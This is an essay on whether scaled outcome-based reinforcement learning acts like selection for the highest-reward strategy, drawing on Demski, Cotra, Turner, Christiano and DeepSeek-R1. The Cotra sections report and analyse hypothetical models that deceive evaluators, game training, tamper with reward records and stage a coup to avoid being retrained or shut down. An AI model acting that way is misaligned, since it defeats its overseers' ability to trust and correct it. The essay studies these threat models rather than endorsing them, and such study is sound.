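# Does Scaled Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning Make Training More Like Selection?

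## Selection, steering and the training of reasoning models

In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models first used it to make answers more agreeable to human readers. Since 2024 they have also used long runs of it to produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

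Some researchers think outcome-based reinforcement learning resembles selection, which generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Others think it is local steering, which changes one model in small steps that each depend on the model's current behaviour. The difference matters because some arguments that advanced AI would seize control depend on the premise that training ends with whichever strategy earns the most reward. Selection from a wide enough range of candidates would tend to find that strategy, but steering from a particular starting point might never come near it.

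### Demski's distinction

The contrast owes much to Abram Demski's post *Selection vs Control* (2019), a reply to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). Hubinger and his coauthors were worried about trained networks that are themselves optimizers, and they used that word only for systems that search internally through a set of possibilities for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Demski thought the word "optimizer" covered two different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities, and Demski asked what sort of space this was.

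A selection process can try any of the available options. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. After many rounds it outputs a single choice. It can construct any candidate in the space and score each one directly, and trying one candidate does not change how good another will be. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way use up only computing time. The simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering over many generations.

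A control process runs only once. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, moves its fins and follows one path. It cannot fly ten trajectories and keep the best, so the others exist only as counterfactuals. Each decision affects both the result and the options that remain afterwards.

Several of his cases fall between an inert object and an agent. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no meaningful sensors or moving parts. A thermostat corrects the temperature through a feedback loop. A plant resembles a very complicated thermostat because it pursues complex goals in a changing environment without an explicit target stored inside it. A chess program involves both control and selection. It acts as a controller during a match, since it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possible continuations and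 evaluating each one.

The nesting can also run the other way, with a controller working inside a search. A clever search has to decide which candidate to examine next, and Demski regards that decision as a control problem because every evaluation uses computing time. He treats local search, which considers only small modifications of the current candidate, as a controller of this kind. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is a local search that repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the score on a sample of data. Demski nevertheless firmly classifies it as selection, because it doesn't matter if the network performs badly for a million steps as long as training eventually produces a good one. He applies the same test to reinforcement learning, which grew out of the study of agents that must perform while they learn, and remarks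 that it is now often used offline to produce agents.

"Local steering" is a narrower idea than Demski's "control". One can agree with Demski that training is a search and still think it explores very little of the search space.

Demski did not claim a sharp boundary between selection and control. His post considers the view that they are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object, and one of Hubinger's coauthors endorsed that view in the comments. An observer applies the selection analysis by looking inside a process at its candidates and scores, and the control analysis by asking how well its one actual output fares in the world. If this view is right, there is no answer in the abstract to whether training is really selection, but there can be an answer to whether the selection analysis predicts what a given training run produces.

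### From pretraining to outcome-based reinforcement learning

A modern language model goes through several kinds of training. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning the whole probability distribution over outputs. The same policy will usually write two different answers if given the same question twice.

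A pretrained network continues text and may not do what a user asks, so developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

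Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The policy then answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the policy for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, because the reward model is a learned approximation of human judgement, and a policy optimised too hard against it starts to get high scores by exploiting its errors. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time.

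Outcome-based reinforcement learning keeps this loop but changes the grader, which is whatever assigns the reward. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Nathan Lambert describes the new grader as a scoring function that returns a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For mathematics, a few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with the known one. For programming, the grader runs the submitted code against tests. For example, a function meant to compute Fibonacci numbers must return 55 for the tenth. Both graders score only the result, not how the model reached it.

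OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known product of such training. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. Its performance kept rising as OpenAI put more computation into reinforcement learning. The announcement does not describe the grader, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted how little OpenAI had published about the training. The claim that o1's reward came mainly from outcomes is therefore an inference, though a common one.

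DeepSeek's work of January 2025 is much better documented. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports two models. For the first, R1-Zero, the researchers skipped fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained network. That network was therefore R1-Zero's base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning begins. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to placing the working between designated markers. The researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long runs. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the same AIME problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

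R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the second model, R1, the team fine-tuned on a few thousand conversational examples, ran a round of reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again, and then ran a final round of reinforcement learning. In that final round, learned reward models scored general requests while rules still scored mathematics and code. The team used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward models. Pretraining, fine-tuning, RLHF and outcome-based training are therefore not always separate stages in that order, and for R1 the last two overlapped.

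Other developers soon followed, and Lambert lists more than twenty technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused a run of this general type, its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, while it strengthened safeguards.

### One problem, sixteen attempts

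One of Lambert's examples, finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, is small enough to follow through the whole loop. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77.

Under the settings Guo and colleagues used for R1-Zero, the policy answers each question sixteen times. A rollout is one complete sampled attempt at the task, including the working. The rollouts differ because a program draws every token at random from the policy's probabilities. Suppose eleven rollouts list the eight primes correctly and get 77. Three wrongly count 1 as a prime and get 78. One omits 19 and gets 58. The last omits 2 and 7 but includes 9, and because these errors cancel, it also gets 77.

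The grader checks only the final number. Twelve rollouts receive the reward for a correct answer and four do not, so the one with the bogus list receives the same reward as the eleven sound ones.

The algorithm then compares each rollout's reward with the average for the sixteen and updates the weights very slightly, so that the tokens in the twelve rewarded rollouts become a little more probable in that context and the tokens in the other four a little less. Rewarding the lucky rollout therefore strengthens the habit of treating 9 as a prime. On other questions the habit will mostly produce wrong answers, and the updates on those will weaken it. A strategy, meaning a general way of tackling tasks that many rollouts can share, becomes more or less common depending on how often it earns reward across a great many questions, and careful listing earns reward more often than careless listing.

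The algorithm then discards all sixteen rollouts rather than storing the best one as a model answer. Their only lasting effect is a small change in the weights, combined with the changes from other questions. The updated policy generates the next rollouts.

Each R1-Zero update used 512 rollouts from 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. The policy generated them in roughly 650 batches of 8,192, each of which supplied sixteen updates. Guo and colleagues went through their questions only about 1.6 times, whereas Lambert mentions training that returns to a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times.

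### Outputs and weights

At the level of outputs, this process looks much like selection. The policy produces many candidate answers to the same question, and the grader evaluates each directly. A failed attempt uses only computing time, and the next attempt starts afresh from the same question. The heat-seeking missile has none of these advantages. Researchers describe the training in similar terms. Guo and colleagues write that pretraining enabled their base model to generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out and optimize the good ones. Lambert writes that the method lets models "lightly search over behavior space".

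Outcome-based reinforcement learning still differs from the textbook case of selection in two ways. First, simulated annealing can in principle construct any candidate, but here the policy itself generates the candidates, so an approach it would almost never write will almost never get a score. Second, training makes the policy somewhat more likely to write rollouts like the winning one, but doesn't keep the winning rollout itself.

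At the level of weights, however, R1-Zero's training repeatedly modified a single network. Each of its 10,400 updates started from the weights the previous one had produced, and no network that behaved quite differently ever competed with it. A selection process over weights would instead build many different networks, run each on the tasks, score them and keep the best. Developers do select among networks, but from few candidates. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used reward-model scores to choose which version of their fine-tuned model to keep. The versions in such a comparison are usually closely related.

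Much of the disagreement about training comes from confusing these levels. A run that scores five million rollouts compares millions of answers, nearly all in the style of the policy at the time, rather than millions of possible minds. Even so, small steps along a single path can add up to a large change. If the rollouts include examples of a better strategy and the rewards keep favouring it, training may end up about where a contest between strategies would have.

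Moreover, selection yields only the best of the candidates tried. The arguments about AI seizing control rest on a stronger assumption, highest-reward selection, which is that training ends with the highest-reward strategy possible, even if the policy did not use it at the start and the designers did not intend it. Outcome-based training can involve an enormous amount of sampling and still miss that strategy if the five million rollouts are variations on a few approaches.

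The question is how far selection among outputs carries over into the weights. When developers train one model by long reinforcement learning, with many rollouts per question and rewards that depend only on results, does it end up at or near the highest-reward strategy possible? "Near" here means close enough that assuming the model has that strategy predicts its behaviour better than its starting point and training path do.

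## The assumption that training finds the highest-reward strategy

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), published by Ajeya Cotra two years before OpenAI released o1, is one of the fullest statements of the takeover argument. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not take over, in an uprising or coup that may be violent, if three assumptions hold. First, companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. Second, they can reach models capable of independent scientific research just by scaling up the training methods of the time. Third, they make only a "naive safety effort", which secures good behaviour in everyday situations but includes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra found the second assumption plausible. She adopted the other two to show what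 would happen without special precautions, and did not claim that they were true.

### Cotra's scenario

In Cotra's story, a fictional company trains one large network by "human feedback on diverse tasks". The company first teaches the network to predict text, video and other data, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning on tasks that include mathematics puzzles, chess, StarCraft, programming, answering questions and giving business advice. Cotra assumes that the resulting model understands the world broadly and can make inventive long-range plans, because without these abilities it could not do the research the company wants.

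Cotra infers that such a model would also have a high degree of situational awareness, her term for a cluster of skills that includes knowing what it is, what forces shaped it and how its actions affect others who hold power. GPT-3 had little of it. It could state that OpenAI had trained it, but it could not reliably use such facts to predict text about its own architecture. Most dogs have more, since they seem to understand that they get scolded less if they steal food when no one is watching. She compares her imagined model to a university student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades. The company wants the model to automate machine-learning research, so it has to understand how engineers train networks and write reward signals. Many of its tasks also involve people, whose ratings reveal what they notice and like.

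A model's evaluators make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks the model earns more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the earth goes round the sun, it would earn more reward by hiding or softening the finding than by reporting it. She expects modern evaluators to have similar blind spots. In milder cases, a model could flatter its evaluators, offer quick fixes that cause problems later, or make a supply chain more efficient from day to day but fragile in a rare crisis.

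Cotra concludes that the company would end up with a model that plays the training game. Such a model makes its behaviour look as good as possible to its judges, and knowingly disregards their intentions when they conflict with reward. She considers several obvious remedies and argues that each changes the details of the game but not the motive to play it. For example, engineers might give the model a fake opportunity to edit the reward scores and punish it for doing so. The model could then learn to refuse only opportunities that the engineers could have faked.

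The harm is limited inside the laboratory, and Cotra notes that employees and politicians manipulate people in similar ways all the time. The danger comes with deployment, when perhaps millions of copies do research faster than people can follow and the overseers resort to crude measures such as profits. By then, a model still pursuing reward could get more of it by seizing the system that records reward than by pleasing the people in charge. If the model tried this too early and the company punished it, Cotra expects it would learn to wait for a better chance, because nobody could punish it after a successful coup.

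### Where the selection assumption enters

The fact that deception would sometimes earn more reward does not by itself imply that the trained model will deceive. To support that inference, Cotra compares straightforward honesty and obedience with playing the training game, which includes behaving honestly whenever honesty earns the most reward. A perfect player can match the honest strategy in those episodes and beat it in the rest. Cotra therefore says that honesty can at best tie on reward, and only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could realise that deception would earn more.

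Suppose that in one episode out of a hundred, deception earns a reward of 1 and honesty earns 0, and that the two strategies earn the same reward in the other ninety-nine. The average reward for deception is then higher by 0.01.

This holds only for a model that makes no mistakes. A model still learning to recognise its opportunities will misjudge some of them. If it also attempts deception in three episodes per hundred where the evaluators catch it, losing a reward of 1 each time, its average falls 0.02 below that of the honest strategy. At that stage, training would push it towards honesty. A commenter in an online discussion of reward and selection argued more generally that if two policies earn equal reward, but a slightly less competent version of one does very badly, gradient descent is less likely to arrive at that one. Training may have to pass through worse strategies to reach the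 best one.

Cotra responds to such doubts mainly by warning that it is "dangerous and brittle" to bet that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a model that transforms science, yet too weak to find a strategy that predictably gets more reward than honesty. She grants that gradient descent may fall short of the optimum in many strange ways, but she sees no reason to expect it to do so in just the ways that would be convenient for people.

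The warning assumes only that training will not settle on honesty when a higher-reward alternative is salient. This is weaker than assuming that training finds the highest-reward strategy. Elsewhere Cotra assumes more, writing that training pushes the model to maximise its expected reward and that the model will act accordingly. The coup in her scenario follows in part because it would maximise reward.

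In the post's *Appendices*, Cotra responds to several people who still expect training to favour honesty. Some of them think honesty is simpler for a network than deceit, because a liar has to maintain one set of beliefs and present another. Cotra accepts that this might lead training to favour honesty if the two strategies earned almost the same reward, but she expects the difference to be significant. She points out that people also find lying hard, yet undercover agents do it when their lives depend on it.

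Others appeal to path dependence, the idea that where training ends depends on what happened along the way. Early on, the model is clumsy and the evaluators catch its tricks, so it might learn an aversion to tricks that persists once it is skilful. Similarly, most children who learn not to steal become adults who don't steal even when they could get away with it. Cotra replies that an aversion to tricks is only one of many dispositions that would go with early success (curiosity is another), and she doubts that it would survive consistent and significant rewards for deception. She also rejects the comparison with a child, because pretraining has already taught the model a great deal, including from papers about reinforcement learning, so it "may latch onto the policy of maximizing reward nearly immediately".

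A third group observes that gradient descent has often worked better than theory predicted. Cotra answers that in practice "better" has meant producing models that score highly, which is the outcome she worries about.

The *Appendices* also consider direct tampering, such as breaking into the software in which evaluators enter their scores. If the model tried this even once, as an experiment, the resulting reward would strengthen whatever led it to try, making another attempt more likely. Cotra regards tampering as more speculative than softer manipulation. Her reasoning doesn't explain why the model would try it the first time.

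Cotra also describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would do something else, such as approach purple ones. Many such successes in different domains would show that people understand how gradient descent falls short of the optimum. This test puts the burden of proof on the optimists, and much of the later argument was about what each side had to show. A critic could fairly ask Cotra to show the opposite, that training reliably finds a higher-reward strategy that the model had shown no sign of using.

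### How the scenario compares with today's training

The training Cotra imagined resembles the training of reasoning models more than the RLHF of 2022. Each of InstructGPT's attempts was a single reply, whereas Cotra imagined episodes of many millions of timesteps, in which the model might investigate an odd phenomenon, run experiments and write a paper about the results. She also let evaluators defer entirely to an automatic score, such as the points in a game, and the evaluation of her programming tasks took account of bugs found by a compiler or interpreter. The training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was closer to this than InstructGPT's, but each rollout was still an attempt at a single question, a much smaller task than a research project.

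In another respect, today's training fits Cotra's argument less well. In her account, deception earns more reward mostly because humans make errors, and a program that compares two numbers has no political opinions and is not affected by flattery. She expected that requiring the model to justify its actions would work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. Automatic graders have other weaknesses, such as test suites that check too little, and these can let a trick earn more than honest work. Her argument does not apply when the check is exact and covers everything the designers want, because honest work then already earns the maximum.

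### Turner's objection

In a 2022 essay, alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not normally produce a reward optimizer, which he defined as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. The essay concerned policy-gradient methods, which include DeepSeek's algorithm.

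Turner argued that a reward in these methods changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, rather than giving the agent a goal. Suppose an engineer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, and the updates strengthen its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to pick it up. They do not strengthen plans to seize the button, because the robot has not been making any.

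Textbooks contain proofs that some reinforcement learning methods converge on the best possible policy. Turner replied that these proofs depend on conditions real training does not meet, above all that the agent keeps trying every action. Any real agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. If people learned under the conditions in the proofs, he wrote, the high reward of cocaine on the other side of the world would propagate back through all their earlier decisions until they travelled there to take it.

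Turner also anticipated the reply that training selects for high reward and so must produce something that wants reward. He answered that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red things all score the same.

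He illustrated the objection in a comment on another post. A gunsmith who knows the principle of natural selection but no biology reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be much fitter than other wolves, and concludes that wolves will eventually develop sniper rifles. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no path of mutations leads to sniper rifles. In the same discussion, Turner imagined a glitch in StarCraft that gives a million points for one exact sequence of 300 actions. AlphaStar, a program that learned the game partly by reinforcement learning, would never perform that sequence in any realistic amount of training, so the million points would have no influence on it.

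The two examples describe different obstacles. The glitch has no effect because the program never tries it. The wolves have no path of small changes to a fitter form. A participant in a separate discussion described this second obstacle for neural networks, saying that whether training pushes towards a high-reward model at all depends on which models are nearby in weight space. If the models around the high-reward one all earn little, gradient steps may never lead to it.

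### The case for reward-directed policies

Paul Christiano, whom Cotra names as the strongest influence on her views about alignment, replied in the comments on Turner's essay. He agreed that gradient descent will not generally find optimal policies. But he argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so he expected gradient descent to favour the reward-directed policy over time. He considered this higher reward a strong prima facie reason to expect training to produce that policy, even though the shape of the loss landscape could complicate matters.

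Christiano also doubted that exploration was the obstacle. He argued that unless designers go to extraordinary lengths to supply perfect rewards, reward will not always match task completion, even when the model behaves as they intended. Ordinary training data would then already favour a model that attends to reward, without the model first having to discover an exotic strategy.

Turner answered that a better score may explain why something ought to happen, but not how it happens. He also thought the comparison with supervised learning was misleading. A supervised learner receives the correct output for each example, so its gradient points towards that output even if the network has never produced it. A reinforcement learner gets feedback only on what it did. Turner is right about the mechanism, but Christiano's argument doesn't need a complete reward-seeking strategy to appear at once, only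 for the model to take the grader into account slightly more in some rollouts than in others and to score higher in those rollouts as a result.

The two sides also disagreed about whether an agent could deliberately avoid a higher reward. Turner described an agent that has learned to value raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it values, it may stay out of the maze, so the larger reward never affects its training. A critic replied that an agent able to predict the effects of its own training would also predict the reward and seek it. The example cannot settle the dispute because its result depends on whether the agent uses its foresight to protect its present values or to obtain reward, which is what the two sides disagree about.

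Turner and Quintin Pope developed these ideas into shard theory, which describes an agent as a collection of context-dependent influences on its decisions, shaped by past rewards. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists nine theses of the theory, as formulated by a researcher writing as LawrenceC. Two are that the reward function is a poor model of what the agent optimises, and that the values an agent forms depend heavily on the path of training.

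LawrenceC accepted some path dependence but expected varied training to limit it. Many things correlate with reward on a single task, as redness did in Turner's example, but far fewer do across thousands of different tasks. An agent that pursues an imperfect proxy for reward will fail on some of those tasks, so training will favour an agent that represents reward itself and pursues it. This is a reason to think that broader training comes closer to selecting the highest-reward strategy. The reason is weaker for runs made up of mathematics and programming tasks with reliable graders, because aiming to solve the problem correlates with reward on nearly all of them.

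### What Turner later withdrew

Turner argued in 2022 that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent had thoughts about reward early enough for training to strengthen them. He saw no obvious reason for an agent that knows nothing about reward to have such thoughts. If it were trained to put away rubbish in a blue room, expecting it to care about reward would be no more justified than expecting it to care about blue walls. He noted at the time that he had not analysed what would change if reinforcement learning began with a pretrained language model.

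In 2025 he withdrew the argument because pretrained language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. Some of their reasoning may therefore concern reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He now considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. His other reasons included that models may pick up the stereotype of a clever AI that always chases reward, which appears in their pretraining text, and then act it out.

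Cotra had made the point about pretraining in her *Appendices* three years earlier. The concession is important because the earlier argument implied that reward-directed reasoning would hardly ever appear in the first rollouts, and nobody can assume that with a pretrained model. But the concession does not show that such reasoning becomes more common at the expense of other reasoning. If a model thinks about the grader in one rollout and only about the problem in another, and both reach the right answer, they receive the same reward.

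Turner kept the rest of his position. He still held that reward is not by definition what a trained system optimises, and still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He added that models that hardcode the answers to tests do not refute his position, because they exploit the task's specification and need not have the reward signal as their goal.

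### Four conditions

The arguments on both sides imply four conditions under which training would approximate highest-reward selection:

1. The policy samples the strategy at some point during training.
2. The reward distinguishes the strategy from its rivals.
3. The update strengthens the strategy itself, and not only the particular instance that earned the reward.
4. Little holds the model near its starting point.

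Training can only reinforce strategies that the policy samples, and the hypothetical AlphaStar glitch fails this condition. Over R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, a strategy used once in a million rollouts would have appeared about five times. One used once in a billion would have had about a 0.5% chance of appearing. These figures assume that the probability stays fixed, but training can change it. A common strategy may lead to a slightly better one, which makes a third more likely, and the policy may eventually sample something that the base model would practically never have written. But each intermediate strategy has to earn enough reward to spread. Similarly, wolves could not evolve sniper rifles because part of a rifle would give them no advantage.

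If honesty and playing the training game earn the same reward in every episode, as in Cotra's tie, the reward can't determine which one training produces. The result then depends on other factors, such as which strategy the model used first or which is easier for the network to represent. Longer training on the same tasks with the same grader would not break the tie, but a new task on which the two strategies earn different rewards could.

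The third condition concerns what the model learns from a success. If a coding task's only test asks for the tenth Fibonacci number, a rollout that simply returns 55 gets rewarded. The update might teach the model to return 55 on this exercise, or it might teach the model to look for weak tests and write whatever passes them, which would earn reward on many other tasks. The reward alone doesn't determine which lesson the model learns. In the earlier example where deception increased reward in one episode out of a hundred, the advantage was large in that episode and small on average. Training could readily strengthen a local trick for that kind of episode, but it would strengthen a general policy of doing whatever earns reward only to the extent that the network treats the trick as an instance of that policy.

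The starting point matters most when training is short, when its steps are small, or when developers penalise the policy for drifting from an earlier version, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Even without a penalty, a model can stay close to its starting point if its existing behaviour earns nearly full reward, because the small remaining differences in score provide little training signal.

All four conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a strategy that appears rarely can still take over if it earns much more reward than its rivals and the run is long. But the other conditions can't make up for one that fails completely. If the policy never samples a strategy, no reward can strengthen it, however large. For training to find the highest-reward strategy, the conditions have to hold for that particular strategy, and nobody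 can say in advance what it is or how far it lies from the base model.

### Arguments that need less than the maximum

Several versions of the takeover argument make a weaker assumption about training. Cotra's comparison between honesty and the training game, for example, needs the four conditions to hold for only one alternative to honesty, playing the training game, which a pretrained model may already be able to describe in words. Training could replace honesty with this strategy even if it missed thousands of better ones.

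Another version drops the assumption that the model wants reward. Cotra finds it very plausible that a trained model would have a complicated set of other motives, related to its training history roughly as human desires relate to genetic fitness. She still expects a takeover attempt, because most motives are easier to satisfy when nobody else controls the model's rewards or can retrain it or shut it down. Her argument that these motives would probably not be benevolent, however, again relies on selection. A model that acted on benevolence simply and openly would have earned less reward than one that did whatever maximised reward, and training would have pushed it to change. A benevolent model that survived would have had to behave as though it were maximising reward, and a model with almost any other long-term goal could have done the same. If training leaves an honest model roughly as it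 was, this argument fails and benevolence is more likely than Cotra supposes.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader family of motives, which includes pursuing reward on the current training episode and pursuing the return on an individual action. Redwood Research does not regard reward-seekers as especially privileged within the family. An argument based on the whole family only requires training to favour any one of several motives that lead the model to do what training reinforces, without singling out reward as the goal.

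In the discussion where he used the wolf example, Turner estimated a roughly 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents would base their decisions primarily on something very close to reward. But he thought it about 60 per cent likely that they would care about reward for its own sake to some extent, for instance by choosing the higher reward when all else was equal.

In the least demanding version, training only makes a model somewhat more inclined to please its graders at the expense of what they intended. Ordinary local steering could do that, starting from small differences between rollouts. Cotra thought the existential threat would come from how the underlying strategy generalised once people had lost close control, not from slight manipulation in the laboratory by itself. So even this version requires training to have strengthened a strategy that extends beyond the tasks on which it earned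 reward.

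## What gets tried: how widely the training explores

Outcome-based training makes far more attempts than early RLHF, but it is harder to establish whether it also explores much more widely, as it is reputed to. Wider exploration would give it a better chance of sampling the highest-reward strategy. Several experiments suggest that the variety of attempts shrinks as training goes on.

### Counting attempts

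Ouyang and colleagues trained each of their InstructGPT policies on 256,000 rollouts, or roughly eight attempts for each of about 31,000 prompts. Responses were limited to about 1,000 tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) describes a similar but smaller run that used synthetic feedback instead of human rankings. The figures for R1-Zero below are calculated from the settings in *DeepSeek-R1*.

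| | Synthetic feedback (2023) | InstructGPT (2022) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total rollouts | 80,000 | 256,000 | 5.3 million |
| Attempts per prompt | 4 | 8 | 26 |
| Longest response allowed (tokens) | 128 | 1,000 | 32,768, later 65,536 |

R1-Zero made about 21 times as many attempts in total as InstructGPT, but only about three times as many per question. Which figure matters depends on the strategy. A trick that works on one particular problem had about 26 chances to appear, while a habit that could help on almost any problem, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, had 5.3 million.

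The limit on response length grew more than either count. DeepSeek doubled it after 8,200 updates, and R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped then, so the old limit had probably been cutting some attempts short. If every rollout in both runs had reached its limit, R1-Zero would have generated roughly 800 times as much text in training as InstructGPT, though the actual ratio may differ.

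Longer responses by themselves widen exploration, because one rollout can contain several attempts. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model squares both sides of an equation, expands the result into an unpromising polynomial, then stops and starts again from the original equation. The policy tries the problem twice, but the grader scores only one final answer. A high token limit also allows strategies that would not fit into 1,000 tokens, such as working through dozens of cases by hand.

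InstructGPT's training was broader than R1-Zero's in one respect, the range of tasks. Its prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted things such as rap lyrics, summaries, translations and advice. R1-Zero was trained only on questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. Such questions give a model little occasion to produce flattery, however many rollouts are sampled.

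### What extra attempts buy

Suppose the policy uses a certain strategy with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance that none of n attempts uses it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When np is much smaller than 1, this is very nearly np.

| Probability per attempt | 64 attempts | 64,000 attempts | 256,000 (InstructGPT) | 5.3 million (R1-Zero) |
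|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.006% | 6% | 23% | 99.5% |
| One in a trillion | practically 0 | 0.000006% | 0.00003% | 0.0005% |

A one-in-a-million strategy would probably have been absent from InstructGPT's training run and almost certainly present in R1-Zero's. The increase in scale makes no practical difference for a one-in-a-trillion strategy.

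In general, 21 times as many rollouts allow training to find strategies about 21 times rarer. That is a modest gain, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. If a strategy depends on twelve choices in a row, each of which the policy makes one time in ten, its probability is one in a trillion. The extra rollouts make up for the rarity of about 1.3 of those twelve choices.

Training can also raise p in stages. Suppose a strategy combines four habits, each of which turns up independently in one rollout in a thousand. The full combination again has a probability of one in a trillion, but each habit alone would turn up thousands of times in a run of R1-Zero's size. If the first habit improves accuracy by itself, training could make it common, say in half of all rollouts, and could then do the same for the second and the third. The combination would then have a probability of about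 one in 8,000, so it would turn up about once, on average, in each batch of 8,192 rollouts that R1-Zero's policy generated.

Each habit still has to increase the reward on its own, which is harder when the grader checks only final answers and gives no credit for partial solutions. The policy usually has to progress from easier questions to harder ones, using habits it learned on the easier ones.

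Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They sampled 64 rollouts from a base model for each of 17,000 mathematics questions and labelled a question hard if all 64 failed. During training, accuracy rose on the hard questions too, though more slowly than on the easy ones. The base model might already have been able to solve some of the hard questions occasionally, because a question it answers correctly one time in a hundred would still produce 64 failures more than half the time.

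The model being trained also determines how likely it is to try each behaviour, so it could in principle keep a behaviour out of training by not trying it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

If training makes new strategies available, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning. The base models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set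 of school word problems, to competition problems from the 2024 AIME.

With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models. But as the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them, somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Similar patterns appeared in programming and visual mathematics problems.

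A trained model can score higher on average than its base model and still solve fewer problems when both get many attempts. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each of them on 2 per cent of attempts, while the trained model solves the first on 90 per cent and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the base model 2 per cent. With 35 attempts at each, the base model solves about 51 per cent of the problems on average, while the trained model solves at most 50 per cent.

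The lists of solved problems are consistent with this. On the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

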